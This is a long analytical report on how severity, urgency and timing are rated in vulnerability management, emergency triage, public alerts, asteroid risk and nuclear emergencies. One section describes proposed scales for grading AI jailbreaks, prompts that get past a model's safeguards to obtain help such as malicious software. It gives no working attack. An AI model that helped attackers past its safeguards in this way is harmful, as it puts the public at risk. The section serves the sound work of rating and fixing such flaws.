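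EPSS has the opposite limitation. Coverage and efficiency count every exploited flaw equally, whether it exposes a restaurant's booking page or a hospital's drug pumps, so a team could achieve excellent coverage and still miss the flaw that mattered most. EPSS forecasts also need regular updating. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, which draws on evidence of about 12,000 flaws exploited each month, found that the previous version had become slightly less accurate over two years. EPSS also estimates only the probability of attack in the next 30 days, not how long a repair will take.

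### Deadlines instead of scores

In 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a public list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and ordered federal agencies to fix each one by a deadline, as SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* reports. The list gives agencies a date for each flaw, so they don't have to work out what a score of 9.1 means for their schedule.

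The reasons for the dates were less clear. According to the security company runZero, most deadlines were two or three weeks, but CISA occasionally allowed only one or three days, and outsiders could only guess why. In June 2026 the agency replaced this practice with a new directive, under which federal agencies must fix high-risk flaws quickly and can defer lower-risk ones, as CISA (2026) announced. It takes account of four factors, which FedRAMP (2026), the government's security programme for cloud services, lists:

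- whether the affected system is exposed to the public internet
- whether the flaw is on the list of exploited flaws
- whether attackers can automate its use
- how much control it gives them

The amount of control concerns severity, while the other three mainly concern how likely an attack is and how quickly it could come. According to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy, CISA links the directive partly to AI, which is leading people to find more flaws and leaving less time to fix them.

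Additions to the list in August 2026 show severity and urgency coming apart. ComplianceHub.Wiki reports that on August 25, CISA listed a flaw in Gitea, a service for storing and sharing code, with a CVSS score of 9.8 and a deadline three days later. The next day it listed six more, including two that dated from 2015. Those two had existed for eleven years, and what they allowed an attacker to do had presumably changed little. The evidence of exploitation was new, and it gave agencies a deadline. (The listing date shows when CISA acted on that evidence, so the attacks may have begun much earlier.)

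These rules account for the time available better than the time a repair takes. The directive's guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch yet. Even when a patch exists, an agency may need ten days to test it on a critical system, and would then miss a three-day deadline by seven days. It may also lack the staff to meet the deadline. Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which Tenable cites, found that the share of listed flaws that organisations had fully fixed fell in 2025, from 38% the year before. When an agency can't repair a flaw in time, it needs a faster response, such as disconnecting the system.

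A decision tree can keep the separate judgements until the end. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, criticised CVSS in 2018 and produced the first version of an alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in 2019. An analyst using SSVC answers a series of questions instead of adding up points.

In CISA's version, the analyst asks whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how badly an attack would affect the organisation's essential work and the public. Each combination of answers leads to one of four outcomes. "Track" means fixing the flaw on the normal schedule, and "Track*" adds closer monitoring. "Attend" means involving supervisors and fixing the flaw sooner than usual. "Act" means involving the organisation's leaders and fixing the flaw as soon as possible.

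These outcomes are instructions, so they are more useful than a number. The answers also remain available, so a reader can check whether a flaw reached "Act" because of its impact or because attacks had begun. But each outcome sets both how senior the people involved must be and how fast the repair must happen. Suppose a railway can remove a dangerous flaw only by replacing all its signalling computers, and its directors have six months to choose a supplier. None of the four outcomes fits, because the directors must make the decision but don't have to make it today.

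### Rating jailbreaks

AI developers are now designing their own scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example to make it write malicious software. Some jailbreaks produce little more than rude language, while others give an attacker expert help. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide its scope is, and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

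None of these is a length of time. Ease of deployment comes closest, because an attacker can use a simple jailbreak sooner than a complicated one. That affects onset time, but a developer can't use it to work out how many days remain or how long better safeguards would take to build.

Anthropic's mid-2026 draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks shows how a severity rating can obscure timing. It has five levels, from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes. Two describe what an attacker gains: how far the jailbreak takes them beyond their existing tools, and how many kinds of attack it works for. The other two, ease of weaponization and discoverability, describe "how quickly the jailbreak can become a real-world problem".

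The assessors then add the four scores. A powerful jailbreak that would take specialists months to find can therefore get the same total as a weaker one that is already public. The developer may have months to repair its safeguards against the powerful jailbreak, but attackers could be using the public one today. Someone who sees only the level can't tell the two cases apart.

Assessors can also raise the final level if the developer has no quick fix. One reason to do this is that attackers will have longer to use the jailbreak and may do more damage in total. But repair time describes the developer's response, not how much harm the jailbreak enables. Two jailbreaks could both reach level 4, one because it helps attackers cause enormous damage and the other because engineers need months to block it, even though they call for different action. The rule is also lopsided, since assessors can't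 lower the level when a fix is quick.

A rating on the draft scale can also go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a model that, once jailbroken, finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Just before then, no other tool could find it, so the jailbreak would have rated as serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, and the same model behaviour would rate 0. A rating therefore needs a date, but the date shows when someone made the assessment, not how soon anyone must act.

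Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks to two decades of experience with CVSS, EPSS and SSVC for lessons for the new scales. One lesson concerns deadlines. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that AI developers dispute the severity of jailbreaks that outside researchers bring them and also decide on their own when to update their safeguards. A shared severity scale could settle some of these disputes, but without agreed repair times, researchers still wouldn't know when developers had to act.

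## Severity and urgency in emergency medicine

The main emergency department triage scales combine severity and urgency in a single rating. A triage nurse considers how ill a patient is, how long that patient can wait, and several other factors, then records one category from 1 to 5. Triage is commonly said to keep the two judgements separate, but the medical schemes that record them separately come from anaesthesia and surgery.

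### The Emergency Severity Index

In the United States, 94% of emergency departments triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse works through the ESI's four questions in order.

The first question is whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or a blood transfusion. A patient who does is level 1. The second is whether the patient is at high risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress. Any of these can mean level 2.

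Level 2 therefore covers very different people. One may have signs of a stroke, another may be suicidal, and a third may be a health worker who feels well but has just pricked a finger on a used needle and needs preventive drugs soon. Danger, suffering and limited time for treatment can each put a patient at level 2, so a colleague who hears only "level 2" can't tell which applies.

For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of resources the patient will use. Two or more means level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Any number of blood and urine tests counts as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. Tablets and crutches don't count. A young man with pain in the lower right of his abdomen is level 3 because he will probably need blood tests, fluids and a scan. A patient who only needs a new prescription for a lost inhaler is level 5.

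This count measures workload and helps a department send simple cases to a faster area, but it is only a rough guide to how long someone can wait. For example, a person with a shallow cut who needs stitches and an X-ray uses two resources and is assigned level 3, the same level as the man with abdominal pain, who may have appendicitis.

Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs of patients in the lower levels. An adult with a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen level below 92% may move up.

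Despite its name, the Emergency Severity Index runs from "most urgent" to "least urgent", and it sets no target times. *Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index* describes an earlier version that included the question "Is this a patient who shouldn't wait?" The Emergency Nurses Association dropped that wording in version 5 because nurses in crowded departments had been choosing levels to match the free beds instead of the patient's condition. Colleagues sometimes pressed them to lower a level when the department was full. This was backwards, because crowding delays treatment, which leaves a sick patient less time to spare and makes the case more urgent.

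### The Manchester system

The Manchester Triage System, which is widely used in Europe, does set a maximum wait for a doctor for each category of patient. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017) describes how a nurse picks one of 52 flowcharts for the patient's main complaint, such as headache, and goes down a list of signs, starting with the most serious. The category depends on the first sign on the list that the patient has.

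The waits vary between countries. Bienzeisler, Becker and colleagues (2024) note this for Germany in *The Effects of Displaying the Time Targets of the Manchester Triage System*.

| Category | Usual maximum wait (minutes) | Maximum wait in Germany (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0 | 0 |
| Very urgent | 10 | 10 |
| Urgent | 60 | 30 |
| Standard | 120 | 90 |
| Non-urgent | 240 | 120 |

The time limits are partly clinical estimates of how long a patient can safely wait and partly promises about service, so a limit can be half as long in Germany without patients there deteriorating twice as fast. The Manchester Triage Group's *Emergency Triage* (2006), the system's own manual, acknowledges that departments set the times locally and that politics influences them as much as medicine does, particularly for the lower categories.

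The manual also explains why the category doesn't follow from the diagnosis. Two patients may both have a sprained ankle, but if one arrives in severe pain and the other in none, their priorities should differ. The nurse also has too little time to make a diagnosis. The category is an urgency rating with a deadline. Severity helps determine the rating, but nobody can infer the severity from it.

### A painful fracture and a quiet infection

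Suppose a man arrives with a broken lower leg. He rates his pain at 10 out of 10, but the nerves and blood supply in the leg are intact.

The other patient, an example from the ESI handbook, is a 72-year-old woman with advanced lung disease and an infected cat bite on her hand. She isn't struggling to breathe, but her pulse is 105 and she is taking 24 breaths a minute, both above the normal limits. She could be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill, though it would be easy to blame her lung disease for these signs. The steroids she inhales may also be weakening her immune response, so she could be sicker than she looks.

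The handbook tells the nurse to accept the man's rating of his pain, treat it with ice and painkillers, and let him wait. He is level 4 if he needs only an X-ray, or level 3 if he also needs an injected painkiller. The woman starts at level 3 because she needs blood tests and intravenous antibiotics. The nurse should then raise her to level 2 because of her vital signs and the bite.

Manchester's general signs could put them in the opposite order. *Autonomic dysreflexia in a tetraplegic patient due to a blocked urethral catheter* reproduces the list, which puts severe pain in the second-highest category, with a ten-minute limit. A "hot adult" is one category lower, and the woman's temperature of 37.5°C probably wouldn't count as hot. On those signs alone she could wait an hour or more, although a more specific sign on her flowchart might put her in a higher category.

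The woman's case is both more severe and more urgent. She could die, and an hour's delay could make that more likely. The man's leg will probably heal about as well if he sees the doctor an hour later. Manchester's general signs put him first because of his pain, which is fair to count because he is already suffering it. But a nurse can often relieve the pain without a doctor, and then the two patients no longer need the same person's time.

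### Separate records in anaesthesia and surgery

Before an operation, an anaesthetist gives the patient a physical status class. In the American Society of Anesthesiologists' *ASA Physical Status Classification System* (2020), class I means a healthy patient, class III a patient with severe disease, and class V a patient who is not expected to survive without the operation. The anaesthetist adds an E, for emergency, to the class if delay would cause "a significant increase in the threat to life or body part".

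A healthy student with a twisted testicle, who may lose it within hours, would be class I with an E. A patient with severe but stable lung disease having a planned hernia repair would be class III without an E. The class and the E guide different decisions. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (2026) explains that patients in class III or above generally need more assessment beforehand and more intensive care during the anaesthetic. The E means that the operation shouldn't wait.

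However, the class is an incomplete measure of severity. It describes the patient's general health, so the student is in class I even though he could lose an organ. OpenAnesthesia's *ASA Physical Status Classification* adds that the class alone has limited value for predicting an individual's risk, and that anaesthetists need to agree more consistently on which class to assign. The E is only a yes or no, so it doesn't distinguish an operation due in ten minutes from one due this evening. The two parts also aren't fully independent, since almost anyone in class V will have an E.

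British hospitals use a finer scale for timing. NCEPOD, a body that reviews the quality of care in the United Kingdom, introduced four classes of operation in 2004. An immediate operation should start within minutes of the decision to operate, an urgent one within hours and an expedited one within days, while an elective operation is planned in advance.

The same operation can fall into all four urgency categories. A surgeon might remove part of the large bowel immediately because of life-threatening bleeding, urgently because the bowel has burst, within days because a blockage is developing, or electively because of a cancer that isn't blocking anything. Fixing a broken bone is often urgent. The cancer is more severe, since it is far more likely to kill, but the fracture needs an operation sooner.

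NCEPOD's definitions mention threats to life and limb, so severity still influences the class, but the class is only meant to convey timing. The patient's notes record the diagnosis separately.

NCEPOD also warns hospitals not to confuse the patient's urgency with the type of operating session. If staff relabel an urgent patient "elective" because a routine list had room, managers cannot see that urgent cases are ending up on routine lists. Nurses who matched ESI levels to free beds made a similar mistake.

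Urgency classes that specify times are easy to check. In figures from the United Kingdom's Royal College of Anaesthetists (RCoA) for patients with unplanned hospital admissions, 71% of the 1,994 patients in the immediate class reached the operating theatre within the audit's two-hour target. The median time was 1.5 hours, much longer than the "within minutes" in the class's definition.

### When treatment would not help

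A train crash or a bombing may injure far more people than rescuers can treat. START, short for "simple triage and rapid treatment", is one method for sorting them. Rescuers first direct everyone who can walk to a separate area. They then check the others' breathing, circulation and ability to follow a simple instruction. Anyone who fails any of these checks needs immediate treatment, and anyone who passes them all can wait.

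If a casualty isn't breathing, the rescuer opens the airway. If breathing starts, that person is an immediate case. If it doesn't, the rescuer attaches a black tag and moves on. In an ordinary emergency department, that patient would be ESI level 1, and a whole team would attempt resuscitation.

Some disaster triage systems also have an "expectant" category for living patients whom rescuers don't expect to save with the available staff and equipment. These patients get pain relief and comfort if possible, and rescuers return to them if more help arrives.

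Suppose two casualties will die within the hour unless a surgeon operates, and there is only one surgical team. An operation would give the first a 5% chance of survival and the second a 90% chance. The team should operate on the second. The cases are equally severe and urgent, but the first casualty has much less to gain.

If a second surgical team arrives, it should operate on the first casualty at once. An expectant tag therefore depends on the rescuers' resources as well as the patient's injuries, and rescuers have to revise it when those resources change. StatPearls, a medical reference work, likewise calls triage a dynamic process in which a patient's status can change.

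### How often nurses choose the wrong category

The largest study of ESI accuracy, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023), covers 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. It compared the level each nurse assigned with what later happened to the patient. A level 3 patient, for example, counted as under-triaged if they later needed a critical intervention, and as over-triaged if they used fewer than two resources. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records without seeing the computer's classifications reached the same result in 96% of cases.

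By this measure, nurses chose the wrong level in 32.2% of visits, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. Because few patients are critically ill, a low overall rate of under-triage can hide frequent errors among those who are. About a third of the patients who needed a critical intervention had been put in levels 3 to 5. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients.

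The over-triage figure probably exaggerates the nurses' mistakes. The health worker with the needle injury might have one round of blood tests and go home with tablets, which don't count as a resource. The study's definitions would then treat level 2 as over-triage, although the current handbook gives this case as an example of level 2. A nurse may also be right to send a patient with chest pain straight in, even if the tests find nothing. Sax and colleagues judged the decisions by outcomes the nurses couldn't have known. The results apply to version 4 of the index, which version 5 has since replaced.

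Zachariasse and colleagues studied the Manchester system in 288,663 patients at two Dutch hospitals and one Portuguese hospital. Their benchmark combined vital signs, treatment and whether the patient was admitted or died. Depending on the hospital, nurses over-triaged 26.9% to 44.0% of adults, under-triaged 6.2% to 14.1%, and recognised 47% to 87% of those who were highly urgent. These rates aren't directly comparable with the Californian ones because the benchmarks differ, but they show that the same system can perform very differently in different hospitals.

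Both studies found more over-triage than under-triage. This bias is partly sensible, because rushing a patient unnecessarily usually does less harm than missing an emergency. But over-triage also fills the department and makes urgent patients wait behind less urgent ones.

Researchers also have to be careful about using deaths to test an urgency scale. *Comment on van wegen et al* (Mirhaghi, 2025) discusses a comparison of three triage systems in which 12.4% of patients in the least urgent category of a Dutch system died in hospital, compared with 6.3% for Manchester and 0.8% for ESI. The original researchers suggested that ESI carried a lower risk of under-triage. That may be right, but a death after two weeks in hospital doesn't show that the patient needed a doctor within ten minutes. Some of those patients may have been gravely ill without needing urgent care, and a scale that measures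 only urgency would correctly put them in a low category.

### Checking again

A patient can become more urgent in the waiting room, so most systems require nurses to reassess waiting patients. On the Canadian scale, nurses watch level 1 patients continuously and recheck level 2 every 15 minutes, level 3 every 30 minutes and level 4 every hour, according to *Anexo 1 Outros estilos de triagem internacionais*, a Portuguese comparison of triage scales. Under ESI, a nurse may raise a waiting patient's level if the patient gets worse but shouldn't lower it.

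Vital signs are useful for these checks because they can reveal a decline that the patient hasn't noticed. The ESI handbook cites an Iranian study of 551 patients whom nurses had moved up from level 3 to level 2. Of these, 97.8% had a raised breathing or heart rate. The figure covers only these patients, so it doesn't show how many others the nurses should have moved up.

British hospitals track patients with the National Early Warning Score, whose second version, NEWS2, dates from 2017. Staff give points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, alertness and temperature, and add two points if the patient is receiving extra oxygen. The total determines how soon to check the patient again and who should come. A patient who scores 0 needs checking at least every 12 hours. A total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent review and hourly checks, and 7 or more calls for an emergency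 team and continuous monitoring. A score of 3 on any single measure also prompts a review, because one reading can be dangerous even when the total is low.

The woman with the cat bite shows why repeated scores are useful. NEWS2 has a separate oxygen scale for patients whose lung disease makes a lower oxygen level the right target. If that scale applies to her, she scores 5, with two points for her breathing rate, one for her pulse and two for receiving extra oxygen. On an ordinary day, with normal breathing and pulse, she would score 2. Staff who knew her usual score would see that something had changed, even though she looked calm.

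Deadlines can also distort how doctors prioritize patients. Bienzeisler and colleagues studied a German hospital that replaced the Manchester target times shown to staff with a list of patients in priority order. Waits in the "very urgent" category fell by about half, while the share of all triaged patients who were seen late rose from 27.6% to 31.4%. The researchers suspect that visible targets had led doctors to concentrate on meeting them, at the expense of the sickest patients. That would fit the earlier experiments in which people chose tasks because they seemed about to expire. However, the evidence is weak because the hospital also moved from paper to electronic triage, and nurses put more patients in the higher categories afterwards.

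### Limits of the medical comparison

Nurses make these errors even though they can examine the patient and, if unsure, take another pulse reading in 15 minutes. People who judge dangers from AI can expect much worse conditions. For example, a developer worried about models three years away can't check them in the same way.

Patients are also fairly easy to compare. Each has one life and one body at stake, so a nurse can rank a stroke above a sprain without much argument. Nobody has a similar common measure for comparing a stolen AI model, a wave of small frauds and a possible pathogen.

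Hospitals also know their base rates. In the Californian departments, about 12.3% of visits led to a hospital admission and 1.3% to intensive care, and researchers could test triage decisions against millions of outcomes. No such record exists for catastrophes involving AI. Forecasters may also wait years to learn whether they were right, while a triage nurse may find out within hours.

The scales leave out lead time almost entirely, which is usually acceptable in hospitals because the treatment already exists. Manchester's ten-minute limit is useful because antibiotics and a doctor are already at hand. If the antibiotics still had to be invented, the hospital would have needed to start work years before the patient arrived, too early for any triage category to identify the need.

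## Severity, urgency and certainty in public warnings

Public warning services separate these judgements more strictly than emergency departments do. In their shared electronic format, the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), the sender of an alert fills in separate fields for urgency, severity and certainty.

In November 2000, an American government report called for a standard way to relay warnings about every kind of hazard. More than 130 emergency managers and technical experts began work on one the next year, according to *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the standards body OASIS. OASIS adopted the first version of the protocol in 2004. An official can now write a single message that sets off sirens and appears on televisions, phones and road signs.

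### What the fields mean

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, adopted the same format in *Common alerting protocol (CAP 1.2)* (2014), which defines five values for each field. A sender can combine any urgency with any severity and certainty, so the values in a row of this table don't have to occur together.

| Urgency | Severity | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: people should act immediately | Extreme: extraordinary threat to life or property | Observed: the event has happened or is happening |
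| Expected: people should act soon, within the next hour | Severe: significant threat to life or property | Likely: probability above about 50% |
| Future: people should act in the near future | Moderate: possible threat to life or property | Possible: probability of about 50% or less |
| Past: people no longer need to act | Minor: minimal or no known threat to life or property | Unlikely: probability of about zero |
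| Unknown: urgency not known | Unknown: severity not known | Unknown: certainty not known |

The urgency values depend on when people should act. The expected start of the event has a separate optional field, "onset". A sender can therefore mark a hurricane two days away "Immediate" if residents have to start leaving now. This is close to defining urgency by slack.

The standard's introduction explains urgency less precisely, as "time available to prepare", which covers the intervention window but not the lead time. The definitions of the five urgency values are a better guide, because the sender has to choose one of those values.

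The severity and certainty fields are less cleanly separated. "Moderate" severity means a *possible* threat, which brings likelihood into a judgement about how bad the event would be. An official who sees a small chance of many deaths could choose "Extreme" because of the deaths or "Moderate" because they are only possible.

Certainty combines likelihood with the quality of the evidence. "Observed" describes what someone has detected, while "Likely" and "Possible" are ranges of probability. A 2% chance and a 45% chance are both "Possible". A sender can partly make up for these wide ranges by putting several descriptions in one alert, such as one for severe flooding that is likely and another for extreme flooding that is only possible. A probability of exactly 50% is "Possible" under the standard, but *Anatomy of a CAP Alert Message*, a short guide on a World Meteorological Organization site,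 counts it as "Likely".

"Unknown" lets a sender admit ignorance instead of guessing. OASIS's *Example Practices* (2013) advises senders to use it only when they don't have the value, and warns against treating "unknown" as "minimal". A threat that would be extreme if it happened is still extreme when nobody can yet estimate its likelihood.

### Which alerts reach American phones

CAP's designers left it to others to decide which combinations deserve a response. One answer is the American rule for Wireless Emergency Alerts, the messages that make every phone in an area sound a loud tone. Under section 10.400 of Title 47, headed *Classification*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, an "imminent threat alert" must reach a minimum value on all three fields:

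- Urgency must be Immediate or Expected.
- Severity must be Extreme or Severe.
- Certainty must be Observed or Likely.

Two hypothetical alerts show how the rule works. In the first, a tornado is on the ground ten minutes from a town. In the second, a river will probably flood a town in three days, and evacuating it will take one day.

| | Tornado | Flood |
|---|---|---|
| When residents should act | Now | Within two days |
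| Urgency | Immediate | Future |
| Severity | Extreme | Extreme |
| Certainty | Observed | Likely |
| Meets the phone rule? | Yes | No |

The flood fails only the urgency requirement for a phone alert. Officials can still announce it on television and online, and can send the phone alert closer to the time people need to leave.

Suppose a landslide blocks the main road out of the second town, so the evacuation will take three days. The flood is as severe, as likely and as far away as before, but residents have to start leaving now. The correct urgency value becomes "Immediate", and the alert meets the rule.

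An alert has to pass all three tests, so a very high value in one field can't make up for a low value in another. Suppose a dam has a 45% chance of failing within the hour and killing 1,000 people. Its certainty is only "Possible", so the alert fails. An alert about a fire with a 55% chance of killing ten people would pass, although the expected number of deaths is 5.5, compared with 450 for the dam. The certainty test prevents many alarms about things that probably won't happen, but it can also block a warning about an improbable catastrophe.

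An alert with "Unknown" in any field also fails to qualify as a phone alert, so "Unknown" has the same effect as "Minimal", which OASIS advises against. An official who sees an extreme threat but can't judge its probability has to choose "Likely" or use another channel.

There are exceptions. The president and the head of the federal emergency agency can send national alerts, and alerts about abducted children have their own criteria. Officials can also send a "public safety message", such as advice to boil water, but only in connection with an alert of another class.

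### Watches, warnings and the British matrix

Weather services also use familiar words to convey urgency and certainty. In the United States, a tornado watch means that conditions favour tornadoes, and people should be ready to act. A tornado warning means that radar has indicated a tornado or someone has seen one, and people should take shelter. A warning is more urgent and more certain than a watch, but the severity of the possible tornado may be the same.

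The words "advisory", "watch" and "warning" are easy to teach, but their meaning depends on the hazard. A tornado warning may leave minutes to act, whereas a winter storm warning can come a day before the snow, so someone who hears only that there is a warning can't tell how long they have to prepare. OASIS notes that the three words don't correspond consistently to CAP's urgency, severity and certainty fields across hazards.

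UK Met Office forecasters place each weather warning on a matrix with four levels of likelihood and four levels of impact, and its position determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. Impact means what the weather would do to people, not how much snow or rain would fall, so the same snowfall can get a higher impact rating when it would strand thousands of commuters.

A red warning requires both high likelihood and high impact. Yellow is harder to interpret, because it can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. The Met Office therefore publishes its matrix of likelihood and impact with a tick in the relevant cell, so readers can see both ratings.

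Neither axis measures time, so a warning's colour doesn't show how soon the weather will arrive. Forecasters can issue a warning up to seven days ahead, and an amber warning may be for tonight or for several days away. The warning lists its start and end times separately, but readers still have to work out how long their preparations will take. A family may need ten minutes to bring in the garden furniture, while a railway may need two days to change its timetable.

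### The Torino and Palermo asteroid scales

Astronomers have two scales for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and only the Palermo scale accounts for how soon the impact would happen. The Torino scale, which is meant for the public, runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability of an impact with its energy. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) proposed the Palermo scale for specialists, partly because two otherwise similar impacts get the same Torino score whether they would happen in 90 days or 90 years.

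A 2005 revision of the Torino scale added some of the timing to the descriptions of its levels. Rayl (2005) reports that the calculation did not change, but the new descriptions gave a better idea of the response each level deserved. In NASA's table, level 3 means at least a 1% chance of a collision that could cause local destruction. Such an encounter deserves attention from the public and officials if it is less than ten years away.

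Asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in early 2025, when astronomers estimated a chance of about 3% that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. The possible impact was less than eight years away, so it deserved public attention. Further observations soon reduced the chance to almost zero.

The Palermo scale compares an asteroid with the ordinary risk from all the others. *The Palermo Technical Impact Hazard Scale*, an explanation of the method, gives this formula:

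Palermo value = log₁₀ [P ÷ (f × T)]

P is the probability of the predicted impact, and T is the number of years until it would happen. The background rate, f, is how often impacts with at least that much energy occur in an average year:

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

E is the energy in megatons of TNT. For a 10-megaton impact, f is about 0.0048, or roughly one impact every 210 years. Multiplying f by T gives the number of such impacts to expect before the predicted date.

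A Palermo value of 0 means the predicted impact is as likely as a background impact during the same period. A value of −2 means it is 1% as likely, and +2 means it is 100 times as likely. Values above 0 generally deserve concern, and those between −2 and 0 deserve careful monitoring.

The next table applies the formula to an invented asteroid with a 2% chance of causing a 10-megaton impact.

| Time to impact | Background impacts expected by then | Palermo value | Torino level |
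|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.0012 | +1.2 | 3 |
| 10 years | 0.048 | −0.4 | 3 |
| 90 years | 0.43 | −1.3 | 3 |

The earlier impact gets a higher Palermo value because fewer background impacts would be expected before it. Chesley and colleagues write that the scale reflects urgency "in a natural way", and it can help astronomers decide where to point their telescopes this week. However, the formula doesn't include how long it would take to stop the asteroid.

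Suppose one asteroid has a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 30 years, and another of the same energy has a 0.2% chance of hitting it in three years. The first is ten times as likely to hit, but its possible impact is ten times as far in the future, so both get a Palermo value of about −0.85. If a mission to deflect either one needed ten years to take effect, the first would leave 20 years of slack. The second could hit seven years before the mission took effect, so governments would have to plan an evacuation instead.

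Chesley and colleagues also propose a measure that leaves out time, the expected energy, which is the probability of an impact multiplied by its energy. Their comparison of real asteroids shows why both measures are useful. A possible impact of asteroid 1997 XF11 in 2040, which astronomers later ruled out with the help of old images, had an expected energy of 4.9 megatons and a Palermo value of −0.45. The much larger asteroid Eros has very roughly a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth about a million years from now. Its expected energy is 160 megatons, but its Palermo value is only −3.9. Eros is the graver danger, but the possible impact is so far off that nobody alive today needs to act on it.

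*Bolygóvédelem és NEO-kockázatok* (Horváth and Horváth, 2025) describes a scale that combines seven factors, including the time remaining, into one score. Like other single scores, it doesn't show whether the asteroid is large or the date is near.

### Nuclear ratings and nuclear instructions

The nuclear industry uses one scale to describe how serious an event was and a separate system to decide what to do during an emergency. The scale, called the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), runs from 0 to 7, and each step up means an event roughly ten times as severe. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. INES ratings help officials explain an event to the public, but the ratings often depend on evidence that is available only afterwards.

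During the Fukushima disaster, the Japanese government had to order evacuations before regulators settled on a final severity rating. On the evening of March 11, 2011, it ordered people within three kilometres of the damaged plant to leave. A day later it extended the evacuation to 20 kilometres. Regulators first gave the accident lower provisional ratings. They raised it to level 7, a more accurate rating, on April 12, a month after the first evacuations.

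Operators make the immediate decision using emergency action levels, which are conditions set in advance that staff can check on their instruments. An American plant that reaches such a level must declare one of four classes of emergency. From lowest to highest, these are an unusual event, an alert, a site area emergency and a general emergency. Staff have 15 minutes to classify the condition once the signs are available, and another 15 minutes after the declaration to notify state and local authorities.

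For example, a plant that loses all its alternating-current power for 15 minutes typically has to declare a site area emergency. The fuel may still be intact, but the backup cooling can't last indefinitely. If engineers restore the power before any damage occurs, INES classes the event as an incident, not an accident. The earlier declaration was still correct because it depended on what could happen next.

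The four classes don't completely separate urgency from severity, because a general emergency usually involves a worse condition than an alert and leaves less time to respond. The advantage of the classes is that staff have already agreed on the condition, the deadline and the people to call, so they don't have to settle these questions while the plant is losing power.

### Defaults, over-warning and false alarms

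Separate fields are useful only if senders think about each one. OASIS advises them to set urgency, severity and certainty for the particular event, not for the type of alert. Its example is the "Special Weather Statement", which American forecasters have used for light snow, thunderstorms and strong winds. If software fills in the same three values for every such statement, recipients learn no more from the fields than from the alert's name. OASIS doesn't measure how often this happens.

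Another problem is over-warning, or alerting people who don't need to act. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the American system, describes several technical causes in *Wireless Emergency Alerts; The Emergency Alert System* (2026). Phone companies use their own identification numbers for alerts, so a phone that switches to another company's network may show the same alert twice. One company also uses different numbers on different generations of its own network. The FCC thinks these differences in numbering may explain some of the duplicate alerts that confused people during the Los Angeles County fires of January 2025.

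Broadcast alerts are even less precise, because everyone watching a channel receives them. An emergency office in King County, Washington, told the FCC that one broadcast alert would cover six counties and about 4.5 million people. During the Los Angeles fires, officials didn't broadcast evacuation orders, because they feared that people outside the danger area would panic or drive towards the fire. As a result, people who did need to leave couldn't get the orders through this channel.

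Over-warning can also lead people to turn off alerts they will need in later emergencies. *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) allows phone companies to let customers opt out of imminent threat alerts. Someone who turns them off after repeated alerts about a distant flood will also miss the next tornado alert. *Comments on the FCC's Proposed Modernization of Wireless Emergency Alerts* (Fry, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which irrelevant alerts, frequent alerts and the intrusive sound all contributed to people opting out.

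The FCC's response also lets the sender choose separately whether the phone makes a noise. FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; Emergency Alert System* (2025) requires phone companies to support silent alerts from March 2028. Some officials currently send no missing-person alerts at night because the tone would wake people who are asleep. A silent alert could still reach truck drivers and others who are awake. Silence can also be right for the most urgent threats, since a tone could reveal where people are hiding from a gunman. But a hurried official could accidentally silence a tornado alert.

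Technical safeguards can also delay a warning. The FCC is considering whether to require digital signatures on older broadcast alerts to make them harder to fake. An earlier advisory report estimated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to an alert. Stations that relay alerts to one another might each add that delay, so three relays could add about 26 seconds. This makes little difference for a flood six hours away, but an earthquake warning may arrive only seconds before the shaking.

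Some alerts are false. On January 13, 2018, a state employee in Hawaii sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. CAP includes a "Cancel" message for such mistakes, but the state had not prepared a correction. The fields can't prevent such an error, because the network can check which values the sender entered but not whether they are true.

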